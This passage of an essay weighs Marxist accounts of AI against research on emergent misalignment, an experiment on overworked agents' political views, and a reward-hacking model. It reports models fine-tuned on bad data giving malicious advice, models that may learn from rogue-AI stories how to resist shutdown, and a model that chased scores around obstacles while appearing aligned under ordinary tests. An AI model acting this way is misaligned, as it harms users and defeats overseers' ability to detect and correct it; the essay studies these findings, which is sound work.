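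Still, "replaying a character" can also mean that the behavior belongs to a scene and ends with it. A role that a user assigns in a conversation does end with the conversation. But fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the character turns up in new conversations with people who never asked for it. This favors reading the character as a lasting disposition, though Dubiński's fishing trips show that it may appear only when something in the conversation recalls the training. A disposition can depend on circumstances, just as someone who is violent only when drunk has a dangerous disposition even when sober.

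The character is also less unified than the word "persona" suggests. Owain Evans, who runs Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the tuned models sometimes answer nicely and sometimes maliciously, and are "not coherent". In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad data. The versions all behaved harmfully, but some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

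On the first reading, stories about rogue AI can help produce machines that act them out, even if the stories are mistaken about what people have to fear. Marxists may not welcome this consequence. Blix and Glimmer may be right that the stories are really about capital, but companies have trained their models on them. If Kutasov and colleagues are also right, those models have learned from the stories how an AI behaves when someone threatens to switch it off.

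### Overworked agents and Marxist views

A lighter experiment raises the same question of whether a model holds views or only repeats them. In early 2026, Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether bad working conditions would change the political views that AI agents express. They reported the results in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, and Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* quoted the main findings that February.

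The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarize a technical document. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the work. The other half had to revise adequate summaries five or six times, and the manager said only that they still didn't fully meet the requirements. The researchers also varied the pay (equal, or unequal for one of three reasons), the manager's tone, and whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced. They tested the 32 combinations (2 × 4 × 2 × 2) in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the end, each agent rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

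Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, at most about a third of a point. It was largest for Claude, at 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Claude agent given repetitive work would express less faith than one given easy work about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the work made no difference. Claude also became more favorable to unions and redistribution. Unequal pay and rude managers had no large effect on any of the models.

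"Marxist" is too strong a word for this, since many people who have never read Marx support unions, and the survey did not test for his theory of value. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist in Kolkata, makes a similar complaint in The Wire's *Can overworked AI turns Marxist*, arguing that the agents only reproduced arguments from their training data and that a model trained heavily on management literature might praise productivity instead.

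That may be so, but the survey can't show it, because a model that had come to hold a view about its work would write much the same things as one merely continuing the story of a worker with an unreasonable boss. The source of the words doesn't settle the question either, since most human Marxists also got theirs from books and other people.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers had agents write notes for future copies of themselves. One Gemini agent advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents that read notes from overworked ones expressed less faith in the system, on average, even though their own work was easy. The attitude outlasted the session, but it may have lasted only in the note, because an agent that reads a complaint and then answers a survey is again continuing a text about bad work.

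A better test would give a fresh copy of the model the record of some other worker's bad day and then ask the copy for its own opinions. If these shifted just as much, the agents' answers would reflect the record in front of them and not a view they had come to hold. Another test would look at conduct, since people who hold a stance usually accept some hardship to act on it, for example by joining a strike. Hall and colleagues plan to study whether such agents shirk or sabotage their tasks, but this experiment measured only what the agents said. Jose and Stastny's model defended one attitude and then developed as though it had another, which is a good reason to test conduct as well as statements.

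### What the results change

The instrument view allows for service to the owner and undirected faults, and emergent misalignment fits neither. No owner wanted the behavior, and capital had nothing to gain from advice to poison a husband. It was not an undirected fault either, because it tended toward malice across a wide range of subjects and researchers could control it through a few directions inside the model. Researchers did cause the behavior by choosing the training data, but they did not choose the behavior itself.

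The experiments are consistent with much of what Marxists say about AI. The characters come from human writing, so they don't undermine the claim about ownership, and they lend some support to the account of AI as past social labor. Owners can also greatly reduce these tendencies with a little retraining, a change of instructions or a batch of better stories. None of the experiments shows that a model cares about anything in Jonas's sense.

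The answers Betley's team collected also don't show a lasting goal. They share a tone, but praising Nazis and recommending expired medicine do not bring about any one outcome. The model had acquired something more like a bad character than a plan. No one tested whether it would try another approach if its first attempt was blocked.

The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained comes closer. It pursued a high score on one task after another and found ways around obstacles to getting it. But when there was no clear grader to satisfy, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or gain rewards beyond the current task. They warn, however, that ordinary tests barely revealed anything wrong with this model, so the lack of evidence for a longer-lasting goal is only modest evidence that it had none.
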